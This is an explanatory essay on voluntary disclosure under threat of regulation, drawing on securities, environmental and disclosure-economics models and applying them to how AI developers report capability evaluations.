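# Voluntary disclosure under threat of regulation: how well it works, and what it could do for AI capability evaluations

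## What voluntary, threatened and compulsory disclosure mean

Disclosure is voluntary when a firm publishes information that no law requires, and mandated when the law requires the information and penalizes omission or falsehood. In a common arrangement between the two, firms write their own reporting standard while a government considers writing one for them. This has happened in finance, pollution control and climate reporting, and it now matters for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

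In the simplest case of disclosure under threat of regulation, a firm knows something that people outside it need to know, such as that its debts are larger than they look or that its new AI model could help an amateur make a weapon. An official tells the firm that if it doesn't publish what it knows, the government will pass a law requiring it to. The firm can publish everything, publish just enough to satisfy the official, or wait to see whether the law passes. Economists, lawyers and regulators disagree about which of these options firms tend to choose, and about whether a law would produce better reports.

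William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the late 1930s, described an arrangement in which the stock exchanges would take the lead in regulating themselves while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", hoping never to use it. The US Supreme Court quoted the line in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). A regulatory threat like this is credible when firms expect that, if they do too little, the government will carry it out and leave them worse off.

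### A scale from free choice to legal duty

In *Self-Regulation*, the legal scholar Anthony Ogus (1997) sorts self-regulatory arrangements by their independence from government and their legal force. Independence ranges from rules private to a group of firms to rules that a minister or public authority must approve. Legal force ranges from standards that firms may ignore, through norms that firms are ostracised for breaking and codes that apply unless a firm can show it met the goal some other way, to binding rules. Legal force is more useful for sorting disclosure, and five positions on that scale cover most cases.

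| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | What a silent firm risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pure voluntary disclosure | Nobody; each firm decides for itself | Suspicion among investors or customers |
| Industry-led standard | Firms, or their association, exchange or task force | The same, plus pressure from other firms |
| Threat-backed framework | The same bodies, with a possible law in view | The same, plus a greater chance of regulation |
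| Comply or explain | Often a regulator or expert committee | A breach of the rules, unless it says publicly why it departed |
| Mandated disclosure | A legislature or regulator | Legal penalties |

A threat of regulation can change why firms follow an industry-led standard without changing the standard itself. Ogus, reviewing earlier studies, reports that self-regulatory bodies in advertising began to enforce their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat of public intervention, and that the same happened among commodity exchanges. He adds that such bodies may not find the threat credible, since intervening is costly for the state too.

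Governments vary in how openly they threaten regulation. The political scientist Kathryn Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, uses a typology from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In a negotiated agreement, government and industry bargain over terms, often with an explicit or implied threat of regulation if the deal fails. A public voluntary programme involves less pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, for example, invited firms releasing 17 listed toxic substances to cut their discharges, and rewarded them with public recognition. Unilateral programmes come from trade associations or other private bodies. Even without an open threat, firms may have regulation in mind. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the main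 benefit of voluntary agreements. The hint of regulation can be very faint, as in the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge by AI companies. Its text leaves room for later laws, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Comply or explain is closer to law than its name suggests. The UK Corporate Governance Code sets out how the boards of listed companies should work. A company may depart from the code's provisions, but the UK Listing Rules require it to disclose the departure and give reasons, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. Singapore uses the same design. In *Explaining "Comply or Explain"*, the Singapore Institute of Directors says that the country's code is commonly mistaken for a voluntary one, when companies are in fact "mandated to make a choice" about whether to comply.

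A company that says only that it has not complied gives the reader little useful information. In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that maintains the British code, wants the company to give the background, justify its alternative, describe the risks and say when it expects to comply. The explanation should be in language a shareholder can follow. For example, a company that keeps its chair beyond nine years should state the criteria it used to decide that the chair should stay.

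At the compulsory end of the scale, the law requires firms to report, as under the US Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934.

### What securities issuers and AI developers report

A securities issuer is a company or public body that raises money by selling shares, bonds or similar claims. It typically publishes a prospectus when it sells them and regular reports afterwards, covering its assets, liabilities, earnings, risks and management. Anyone can read these documents, but they are mainly for investors and the analysts and journalists who interpret them for investors. Issuers are usually expected to disclose information that is material, meaning that it would matter to an investor's decision. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), in *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, contrast this with the "double materiality" that the European Union adopted for large companies, under which a firm also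 reports its effects on society and the environment. Because a firm does not pay for the harm it does to others, its investors may have no financial reason to ask about that harm. Much of what outsiders want to know about a dangerous AI model concerns harm of this kind.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially whether it has abilities that could cause serious harm. One method is a benchmark, which scores the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Another is a human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. A third is red-teaming, in which testers try to get the model to behave harmfully. These methods are new, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so a developer reporting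 a score has much less settled practice to follow than an accountant reporting a profit.

The developer publishes a model report, which accompanies a model and describes the tests and their results. Some developers call it a system card or a model card. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency, and described "systemic opacity in key areas".

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It covers the developer's models in general and comes before the model reports, which each give the evidence for one model. Some frameworks also include promises about disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of these policies, quotes one developer's pledge to publish evaluations and each model's risk classification while limiting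 security hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information. The developer decides how much to withhold for those two reasons.

Details of how a test was run and scored can change what its results show. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 45% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and that biologists with doctorates averaged 58%. The test had 100 questions, and the model's safeguards made it refuse 20 of them, which the developer scored as wrong. The model was right on 56% of the 80 questions it answered. With so few questions, the 45% score also has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. A reader who knows these details can't conclude that the model is weaker than the experts, especially if a malicious user could get around the safeguards.

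Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, can matter just as much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, gives an illustration in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software support, more computing resources and the best of five attempts. Imaginary experts average 62% on the same test. The standard has 28 criteria, which cover the threat the test relates to, how evaluators built and graded it, which version of the model they tested and with what elicitation, how certain the scores are, how humans performed, and how the developer reached its conclusion. Under the standard, developers should also state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they set those thresholds before running the test. STREAM grades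 only the reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion while describing a badly flawed test.

### Six tests of transparency

A firm can publish two hundred pages and leave out the one fact that matters, so the length of a report is a poor guide to transparency. Six questions give a better one:

1. How many firms report?
2. How much do they report?
3. Can a reader compare one firm's report with another's?
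4. Are the reports accurate?
5. Do they arrive in time to be useful?
6. Does bad news appear in them?

Disclosure can be widespread but uninformative. Christensen and colleagues cite figures from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, a standard setter, showing that 83% of companies registered with the SEC put some sustainability information in their filings. Yet about half of registered companies gave fairly generic or boilerplate information, and investors complained that they could not compare what they read.

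Someone outside the firm is usually needed to check whether a disclosure is accurate. When the FRC reviewed annual reports, it found several companies that claimed full compliance with the UK code although they had clearly departed from it. Under "comply or explain", they could have disclosed the departures and given their reasons. For similar reasons, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach to AI developers, with independent checks.

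Disclosure is timely if it reaches readers while they can still act on it. An investor who learns of a company's loss after buying its shares has learned too late. For an AI model, the deadline is often its release, especially if anyone can download the model, because the developer may then be unable to take it back. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, therefore includes a timeline from when a test is run to when its results are released, with a record of who received them at each stage.

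Bad news is the hardest of the six to check, because a report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the worst result. McCaslin and colleagues describe one way this happens with AI. A developer reports only the scores of a model with its safeguards in place, which makes the model look less dangerous than it might prove once users find ways around the safeguards. *Evaluation Cards* uses the term "file-drawer" risk for evaluations that someone ran but never reported. An outsider can learn about these evaluations only through access to the firm or a leak.

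More detail is not always better, because a full account of how an AI model was tested for biological weapons capabilities could help somebody build such a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold such details from the public, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the model report.

### Why the effect of a threat is hard to measure

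Comparing firms that joined a voluntary standard with firms that did not can mislead researchers about the standard's effect, because firms choose whether to join. A company with a clean safety record has little to lose by publishing its accident figures, so a researcher who finds that companies that publish are safer may only have found that safer companies are more willing to publish. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih make the general point in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that the decision to participate may be correlated with the outcome under study.

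This selection problem can make a programme look either better or worse than it is. Harrison recounts a dispute about this over the energy conservation schemes of the 1970s. Some analysts argued that simple comparisons overstated the benefit, because the people and firms who joined were those who could comply most cheaply and would have done much of it anyway. Another analyst, Keating, replied that participants joined because they had the most to gain from the programme and would have done less than everybody else without it, in which case the comparisons understate the benefit. Harrison, following Keating, expects overstatement to be the bigger worry where a programme offers no subsidy, and most disclosure standards offer none.

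Harrison also separates three baselines: disclosure in the starting year, disclosure without the threat, and disclosure under regulation. The choice among them can change whether a programme appears to have worked. In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, 40 publish a certain figure before a government threatens to require it, and 70 publish it afterwards. Compared with the starting year, the gain is 30 firms. If 15 of those would have started publishing anyway because their investors were asking, the threat accounts for only the other 15. If a law would have led 95 firms to publish, the voluntary programme fell 25 short. Harrison argues that when firms act because of a threat, the comparison with regulation is often the relevant one. However, the second and third baselines can't be observed. Firms outside the programme are a doubtful substitute for an industry without the threat, since they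 have heard it too.

Douglas's own campaign, which concerned the governance of the New York Stock Exchange rather than disclosure, shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a threat from other causes. The SEC Historical Society recounts that Douglas spent the winter of 1937–38 pressing the Exchange to reorganise itself and threatened to take it over, while an old guard led by the broker Richard Whitney resisted. In March 1938 prosecutors indicted Whitney for fraud. The Exchange expelled him and shortly afterwards accepted a paid president and public representatives on its governing board. It had resisted the threat alone for months, which suggests that the scandal was the main cause of the change. But SEC pressure may also have mattered, since regional exchanges had begun to reorganise along the SEC's lines after it imposed a trading rule in January, apparently before the scandal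 broke.

A threat that a government rarely carries out is even harder to interpret. The SEC held a reserve power to change the exchanges' rules, and Jennings (1964), in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*, counted only one use of it in thirty years. The exchanges may have behaved well enough that the SEC didn't need to step in, or they may have stopped expecting it to. Jennings leaned towards the second explanation. He called the Commission "a rather tame watchdog" and pointed to a complete breakdown of self-regulation at the American Stock Exchange.

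Researchers also need data on what firms did, and voluntary programmes are bad at supplying it. Harrison reports that of 137 voluntary agreements the European Commission studied in 1997, 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results, and 47 did not require any monitoring. Firms that do volunteer figures may choose flattering ones. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite earlier work by Kim and Lyon that found a strategic bias in the greenhouse gas reductions firms voluntarily reported to the US government. Vidovic and Khanna therefore evaluated the 33/50 programme using the Toxics Release Inventory, a register of emissions that US law already required firms to report.

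## The case that firms and exchanges disclose enough without a law

Some economists and lawyers think firms will reveal what they know without a law or the threat of one. They argue that buyers assume the worst about a silent firm, so almost every firm does better by disclosing. They also argue that stock exchanges earn more when investors trust the market, so exchanges have their own reasons to make companies report. Both arguments are against requiring disclosure, not against laws that prohibit lying.

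### Why silence looks like bad news

The first argument rests on a process called unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box vaguely but not falsely. If the seller writes "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well state the true number.

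The same thing happens in an industry of many firms. Suppose their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm publishes its quality, buyers pay each one 50, the average. A firm of quality 80 can then raise its price from 50 to 80 by publishing, and every other firm above 50 has the same reason to publish. Once those firms have published, the rest average only 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 have a reason to publish too.

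| Round | Quality of the silent firms | What buyers pay for silence | Firms that now speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 |

After seven rounds, only firms with a quality below 1 are still silent. To find where the process ends, let x be the quality at which a firm does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Disclosing earns it x, and silence earns it the average quality of the firms below it, which is x/2. These are equal only when x = 0, so every firm discloses except perhaps the worst, which has nothing to gain or lose.

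The rounds only make the logic easier to follow. In the theory, everyone works through all of them at once, and buyers need no past experience of the seller. Grossman thought the result fairly obvious where many firms compete, and was more interested in a monopolist selling a new product, the kind buyers know least about. He proved that the monopolist can't pass off a bad product as average, as long as its customers reason like the buyers of apples.

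*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever is missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, the government has no reason to require it. He thought a broad legal duty to disclose might even do harm. If a company must disclose every material fact, buyers can sue over one it left out when something later goes wrong. The company therefore protects itself by publishing an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, which may make it harder for buyers to tell a good company from a bad one.

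### When disclosure has a cost

In practice, firms withhold plenty of information. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia offered one explanation in 1983, which was that disclosure has drawbacks for the firm, since it may have to pay an auditor or may give useful information to a competitor.

Suppose that publishing costs each firm in the example 10. A firm of quality x that publishes now ends up with x − 10. If it stays silent along with every firm below it, buyers pay it x/2. The firm on the borderline does equally well either way:

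x − 10 = x/2

x/2 = 10

x = 20

Firms of quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers pay them 10 each, which is their true average quality. A firm of quality 15 would keep 5 after paying the publishing cost of 10, so it stays silent. A firm of quality 25 would keep 15, so it publishes. In this example the cutoff is always twice the cost of publishing, and no firm publishes if the cost is 50 or more.

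The cost of disclosure means buyers can infer less from a firm's silence. Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* that they can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or good news that isn't good enough to justify the expense. Zhu adds that revealing a commercial secret may cost a firm less as the secret ages, which might explain why some firms publish late instead of never.

How much a disclosure helps competitors depends on its content. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for a Stanford course, contrasts two kinds of good news. A firm is happy to announce its own technical advance, because rivals may be discouraged and produce less. If it announces that demand is booming for a product its rivals also sell, they may expand or new ones may enter the market. The firm then has a reason to keep quiet about its success, which the simple version of unraveling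 doesn't allow for.

Buyers in the example still value silent firms correctly on average, but they overpay by 10 for the worst firm and underpay by nearly 10 for those just below the borderline. These errors cancel out for an investor who holds shares in many such firms. But someone the worst firm's product might injure would want to know which firm it is.

Firms can also disclose too much. In the example, 80% of firms pay 10 each to publish, or 8 per firm across the whole industry, yet the average price remains 50. Smith notes that a firm would be better off if it could commit never to disclose. *Essays on Mandatory Disclosure and Enforcement* (2019), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a model to argue for a narrow law. In the model, a duty to report only unfavourable events can reduce this waste, because silence then suggests that nothing bad has happened and a sound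 firm has less need to pay for proof.

### When the firm may have nothing to report

Managers have an obvious reason to withhold commercial secrets. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why they also withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one who has no news.

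Suppose publishing is free again, but outsiders think there is a one-in-two chance that any given firm doesn't know its own quality. Take 200 firms. A hundred of them don't know, have no way to prove that they don't, and are worth 50 on average. The other hundred do know, and their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. If those below x stay silent, there are x of them, worth x/2 on average. Buyers therefore value silence at the average of the two groups:

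(100 × 50 + x × x/2) / (100 + x)

The borderline firm gets x by publishing, so the value of silence must also be x:

5,000 + x²/2 = 100x + x²

x² + 200x − 10,000 = 0

x = −100 + √20,000 ≈ 41.4

Firms that know their quality is below about 41 stay silent. The firms harmed are those that don't know their quality, which are worth 50 on average but sell for 41.

Even a small doubt about whether firms have information lets many of them stay silent. If only one firm in ten lacks information, the same calculation puts the borderline at about 24, and if only one in a hundred does, it is still about 9. This doubt protects silent firms only while outsiders can't resolve it, so anything that shows whether a firm has the information, such as a public register of tests, would bring unraveling closer.

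Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, as when a company redacts a contract that it must file with the SEC. Dye's model suits a drug company whose trial results arrive at unpredictable times, and might suit an AI developer that may not have run a test. Neither model fits earnings forecasts well. Managers very likely know something useful about their firm's earnings, and they announce bad news more often than the models predict. Smith's possible explanations include fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for candour. Concern for reputation supports the case for leaving firms alone, but fear of lawsuits depends on the law.

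### What buyers must be able to check and work out

*Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) lists four conditions for unraveling: investors know that the firm has information, disclosure is free, disclosures are credible, and both sides correctly anticipate what the other will do. Models by Verrecchia and Dye relax the first two.

Anyone with a scale can check a seller's claim about the weight of a diamond, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is harder to check, partly because nobody has said what "best" means. Grossman argued that a warranty can sometimes substitute for a claim buyers can't check. A carmaker may be unable to prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down. That promise would be expensive for a maker of bad cars, and buyers with a full warranty needn't care about quality anyway. This works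 only if everyone can see when the product has failed and the seller can pay for the damage. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often.

Milgrom's buyer also has the unusual ability to tell whether the salesman has reported everything he knows. Milgrom considered a second buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. If the salesman has ten facts and the buyer can absorb three, the salesman reports the three most favourable. The buyer understands this and infers that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but can't learn how bad they are. Readers of a long, technical report may often be in this position.

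A buyer may also not know what to ask. Grossman admitted that a duty to disclose seems useful in such cases. His example was a house, which can have so many defects that no buyer could list them all and a seller would find it very expensive to certify each part as sound. Requiring the seller to report any known defect is cheaper. Because of such exceptions and the problem of costs, Grossman told readers to treat his conclusion against disclosure laws with "extreme caution".

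The fourth condition is demanding for firms as well as buyers. Bourveau and colleagues use a model in which firms differ in how many steps ahead they think. A firm that thinks one step ahead assumes that others disclose at random, so it publishes only if it is above average. A firm that thinks two steps ahead expects the above-average firms to publish, so it publishes even at a below-average quality of 30. Only a firm that follows the reasoning to the end arrives at full disclosure. Firms may improve with practice. Bourveau and colleagues infer this from American streetcar companies of the 1890s, almost all of which came to publish their earnings within eight quarterly issues of a new investors' supplement.

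### Why an exchange might write good rules

Even if unraveling is slow or incomplete, a stock exchange can speed it up by making disclosure a condition of listing. In *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, the law professor Mahoney (2003) argues that exchanges should write the rules on disclosure, accounting and corporate governance. He focuses on who has a reason to want good rules. He is unpersuaded by the usual case for self-regulation, that the industry knows more than the government, because anybody who wanted good rules could hire the experts.

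An exchange makes money when people trade. Brokers who own an exchange earn commissions, and a for-profit exchange earns fees and sells market data. Investors trade more willingly when they trust what companies tell them, so the exchange should adopt any rule that is worth more to investors than it costs. Elected officials, by contrast, get little credit for a healthy market but a lot of blame for a crash. Mahoney cites the legal historian Stuart Banner, who found that every important securities statute in England and the United States since the late 17th century followed a crash. After a crash the public wants stability, and established firms can use that to obtain rules that hold back their competitors.

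Mahoney lists four objections to this. One is that an exchange may face little competition and so have little reason to write good rules. He replies that a monopolist still gains by improving its product whenever customers will pay more than the improvement costs, so they get the same rules at a higher price. A subtler version of the objection is that an exchange's members, who include brokers and market makers, may fight over the profits and choose rules that suit the winners instead of investors. Mahoney accepts that this can happen where an exchange has market power and that the evidence on market power was inconclusive, but he thought competition was growing. Competition was still limited in September 2003, when 74 of the 500 companies in the Standard & Poor's index traded on Nasdaq and the largest electronic network handled about 3% of trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

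Competition between exchanges could also weaken enforcement, since a large company accused of breaking the rules could threaten to move to a rival. Mahoney answers that investors can leave too, so an exchange that protects a dishonest company loses more in trading than it gains by keeping the listing. He adds that only a few well-informed investors need to notice the problem, because their trades will move the price. But investors failed to see what was wrong at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Mahoney concedes this but says that regulators missed it too. The government therefore did no better in that case, but his claim about watchful investors still looks weak.

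Disclosure also affects people who never trade on the exchange, such as competitors, suppliers and employees. The exchange can't charge them for the benefit, so it may require too little disclosure. Mahoney places such outside effects on a spectrum from a better breakfast cereal, which improves the mood of the eater's family, to a factory that dumps toxic waste upstream of a town. He puts securities disclosure near the cereal. Scholars most often cite the effect that published profits attract new competitors, and Mahoney answers that the expense of compliance keeps other competitors out. His reply is reasonable for company accounts, but it would not apply to a firm hiding the fact that its product endangers strangers, which is much closer to the toxic waste.

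Mahoney considers weak sanctions the most serious objection to relying on exchanges. An exchange's main threat is delisting, which is too severe a penalty for a late report but won't deter a desperate company. A company secretly close to bankruptcy would fail at once if it told the truth. If it hides the truth and the exchange finds out, delisting destroys it, but it ends up no worse off than if it had been honest. If nobody finds out, it may raise new money and survive, so it has every reason to conceal. Suspending trading in its shares for a few days would mostly hurt its investors.

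Exchanges could deal with part of this by contract. A listing agreement could set out fines for each kind of breach, require a deposit to cover them, and give the exchange's staff access to the company's records. Mahoney admits that exchanges didn't write such detailed agreements before the SEC existed, when they had the most reason to. He also admits that no contract can match a government's power to issue subpoenas and search offices. He therefore proposes that exchanges write the disclosure rules and that the SEC punish companies that break them.

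### What the view predicts

If this view is right, a law that requires listed firms to disclose should add little to what they already publish. Good and average firms will already have disclosed, because investors suspect firms that stay silent, and the exchange will have pressed the rest to do so. New disclosures should come mainly from weak firms and firms with commercial secrets, and should seldom surprise investors. Researchers have tested these predictions with evidence from American markets before and after the securities laws of the 1930s.

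The less disclosure costs, the less a law should add. In the example, when publishing costs 10, a law would make the lowest 20% of firms disclose, but buyers had already priced each of them to within 10 points of its true quality. At a cost of 30, it would make the lowest 60% disclose, including some that buyers had mispriced by 30 points. Where buyers can't tell whether a firm has information, a duty to disclose may change little unless an inspector can check, because a firm with bad news can still claim to have no information.

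## The case for industry standards under a regulatory threat

Even if silence looks like bad news, some firms still do better by keeping quiet, because disclosure is expensive or because nobody can tell what they know. Many economists think that the threat of a law can persuade these firms to disclose, and that a good industry standard may then make the law unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes a March 1995 Wall Street Journal report on a typical case. Six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) to try to head off legal restrictions.

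Supporters claim that an industry standard has several advantages over a law. Firms can start reporting without waiting for a legislature, and they know better than officials which figures exist and what they mean. They can also rewrite the standard quickly when their products change. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, add that firms with more flexibility may comply more cheaply and that the government may spend less on administration.

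Some of these advantages are open to doubt. Mahoney's reply that a government could hire the same experts applies here too. Because industry standards are easy to rewrite, firms can also weaken them once the threat has passed. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a journal article that models regulators, firms and boycotts together, concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

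Most of the theory concerns pollution. Segerson (2018) reviews it in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* and notes that some scholars expect voluntary programmes to work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Segerson considers threats separately from other motives, such as subsidies, because they raise problems of their own.

### How a threat produces a deal

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998). A regulator and a firm, or an industry's representative, negotiate over how much the firm will do to protect the environment. If they agree, the firm does what it promised and the regulator stops seeking a law. If they don't, there is a fixed probability that the legislature passes a law the firm must obey. The firm wants to spend as little as possible, while the regulator wants the greatest benefit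 to society after costs. Each compares the proposed deal with what it would expect if it refused.

Suppose they are negotiating about disclosure. A law would require 10 items of information at a cost of 1 each, and it has a 0.5 chance of passing. Voluntary reporting costs only 0.8 an item, because firms can use their own formats and records. If firms refuse a deal, their expected cost is

0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5

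A deal for q items would cost them 0.8q, so they accept if

0.8q ≤ 5

q ≤ 6.25

The public, which the regulator represents, values every item equally. If it waits for the law, it has a 50% chance of getting ten items and otherwise gets none, for an average of five. It therefore gains from any deal for more than five items. With a deal for six, the public gets one more item than it would expect from waiting, and firms spend 4.8 instead of an expected 5.

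Bargaining power decides where the deal falls between 5 and 6.25. A regulator who could make a single final offer would ask for 6.25, and firms in the same position would offer barely more than 5. If the two sides were equally strong, they would settle halfway, at about 5.6. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the one with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

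The probability of a law matters much more than bargaining power in this example:

| Chance that the law passes | Least the public should accept | Most that firms will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 items | 2.5 items |
| 0.5 | 5 items | 6.25 items |
| 0.8 | 8 items | 10 items |

If the law has a 0.2 probability of passing, firms accept only a quarter of what it would require. At 0.8, a tough regulator could get all of it without a law. In their 1997 paper, Segerson and Miceli also find that, with a single firm, a greater threat generally makes the firm do more. A deal that benefits both sides always exists in that case, and a large enough threat makes the best outcome for society possible, though not guaranteed.

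A deal for 2.5 items therefore gives the public more than it could expect from a law that will probably not pass, but much less than the law would give if it passed. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that voluntary agreements may often be weak tools of this kind, which governments use when political opposition rules out a stronger policy.

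The two sides may have room for a deal even if voluntary reporting is no cheaper. Suppose firms already have the first few items on file but need new tests to produce the last few, so that q items cost q²/10 with or without a law. Ten items still cost 10, and refusing a deal still costs 5 on average. Firms now accept up to

q²/10 = 5

q = √50 ≈ 7.1

Firms prefer disclosing seven items for certain to an even chance of having to disclose ten or none, because the last three items cost more than the first seven combined. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, rely on this preference for certainty, which the regulator in their model shares, and on the effort the regulator saves by not having to get a law passed. They acknowledge that the argument depends on an imperfect legislature, since the regulator would not need a deal if legislators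 could be relied on to pass the best possible law.

### Acting before the regulator asks

Firms can also publish a few items before any negotiation begins. Fleckinger and Glachant show that this can leave the public worse off. In their model, the probability of a law depends on how hard the regulator works to gather evidence and persuade legislators, and the regulator works harder when the law would achieve more.

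Take the firms whose costs rise with each item, and suppose they publish three items unasked. A law would now add seven items instead of ten. If the regulator's effort falls so that the probability of a law drops in proportion, it goes from 0.5 to 0.35. Firms that refuse a deal then face a 0.35 chance of paying 10 and a 0.65 chance of paying only 0.9, the cost of the three items they already publish:

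0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ 4.1

Refusing a deal used to mean a loss of 5 for the companies. That loss is now smaller, so the most they will accept in a deal falls from 7.1 items to 6.4, including the three they volunteered. A regulator tough enough to get the maximum therefore gets 0.7 fewer items.

The same three items help the public if the regulator can't negotiate and has to rely on a law. Because the public keeps three items even if the law fails, it can expect 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 3 = 5.45 items instead of 5. The regulator also spends less effort. So whether early voluntary disclosure helps the public depends on what the regulator would have done next.

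In the model, firms act before a negotiation only when they expect the regulator to negotiate hard, because they can wait for a lenient deal from a weak regulator. Fleckinger and Glachant find that forbidding regulators to make deals would help where the regulator is a weak negotiator and do harm where it is a strong one.

Their result holds even when firms lobby against the law, but only if the regulator can influence whether a law passes. If the regulator can influence only how strict the law is, acting early makes no difference to social welfare. The result also depends on the order of events. Fleckinger and Glachant describe an earlier model in which the regulator tries for a law first and offers a subsidised agreement only if that fails. In that model, self-regulation improves welfare.

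### Keeping campaigners at home

According to *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004), firms take a threat seriously only if at least one determined group will work to push a law through. Firms can therefore also avoid regulation by doing enough voluntarily that campaigners no longer think a law is worth the effort. Economists call this preemption, though US lawyers use that word for national law overriding state law.

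In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby over a stricter rule. Organising takes effort before it wins consumers anything, because they must learn about the problem, find one another and agree on a strategy, and firms can take advantage of this.

Suppose a campaign for the ten-item law has a 0.5 chance of success and costs campaigners as much as two items are worth to them. If firms already publish six items, the law would add four, so a campaign would gain two on average. That gain only covers the campaign's cost, so the campaigners don't run one. Publishing the six items costs firms 4.8, at 0.8 each. If they published nothing and fought the campaign, they would pay 5 on average, so preemption is slightly cheaper.

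If the campaign costs 3, firms need to publish only four items to prevent it. If it costs 5 or more, the campaigners would never start, so firms publish nothing. If it costs only 1, firms would have to publish eight items to prevent it, at a cost of 6.4, and they would rather publish nothing and risk the law.

Campaigners can therefore be worse off when campaigning costs less. If a campaign costs 2, they get six items without running one, but if it costs 1, they get five on average and have to pay for the campaign. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues question whether governments should subsidise consumer groups that take part in politics.

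They also find that preemption can benefit both sides, even compared with the rule that a campaign would have won. In their main case, voluntary action only partly replaces what a law would require, so if campaigners still pushed for a law, voluntary and legal controls together would be stricter than if firms had done nothing. If campaigners choose not to push for one, they must prefer the voluntary action alone. This conclusion requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

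The model also assumes that firms can't undo their voluntary actions, such as rebuilding a factory to pollute less. Disclosure is much easier to reverse, because a firm can drop an item from next year's report once the campaign has broken up. The campaigners would then have to spend time and money organising again.

Maxwell and colleagues offer some field evidence that firms respond to campaigners, since toxic releases were lower in US states with more members of conservation groups. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested experimentally how voters, activists and government officials reacted to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. That supports the idea that firms can reduce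 demand for a law with fairly modest commitments. It doesn't establish that the public gets enough in return, because people may stop pressing for a law when they see a programme, without working out what the law would have given them.

### When the threat is uncertain

In the bargaining example, a more likely law always makes firms accept more. Lyon and Maxwell show that this can fail when firms are trying to preempt a campaign. Suppose a campaign costs 1.6 and everything else stays as before:

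| Chance that a campaign wins the law | Items needed to prevent it | Cost of those items | Expected cost of publishing nothing | What firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | Publish 2 items |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | Publish nothing |
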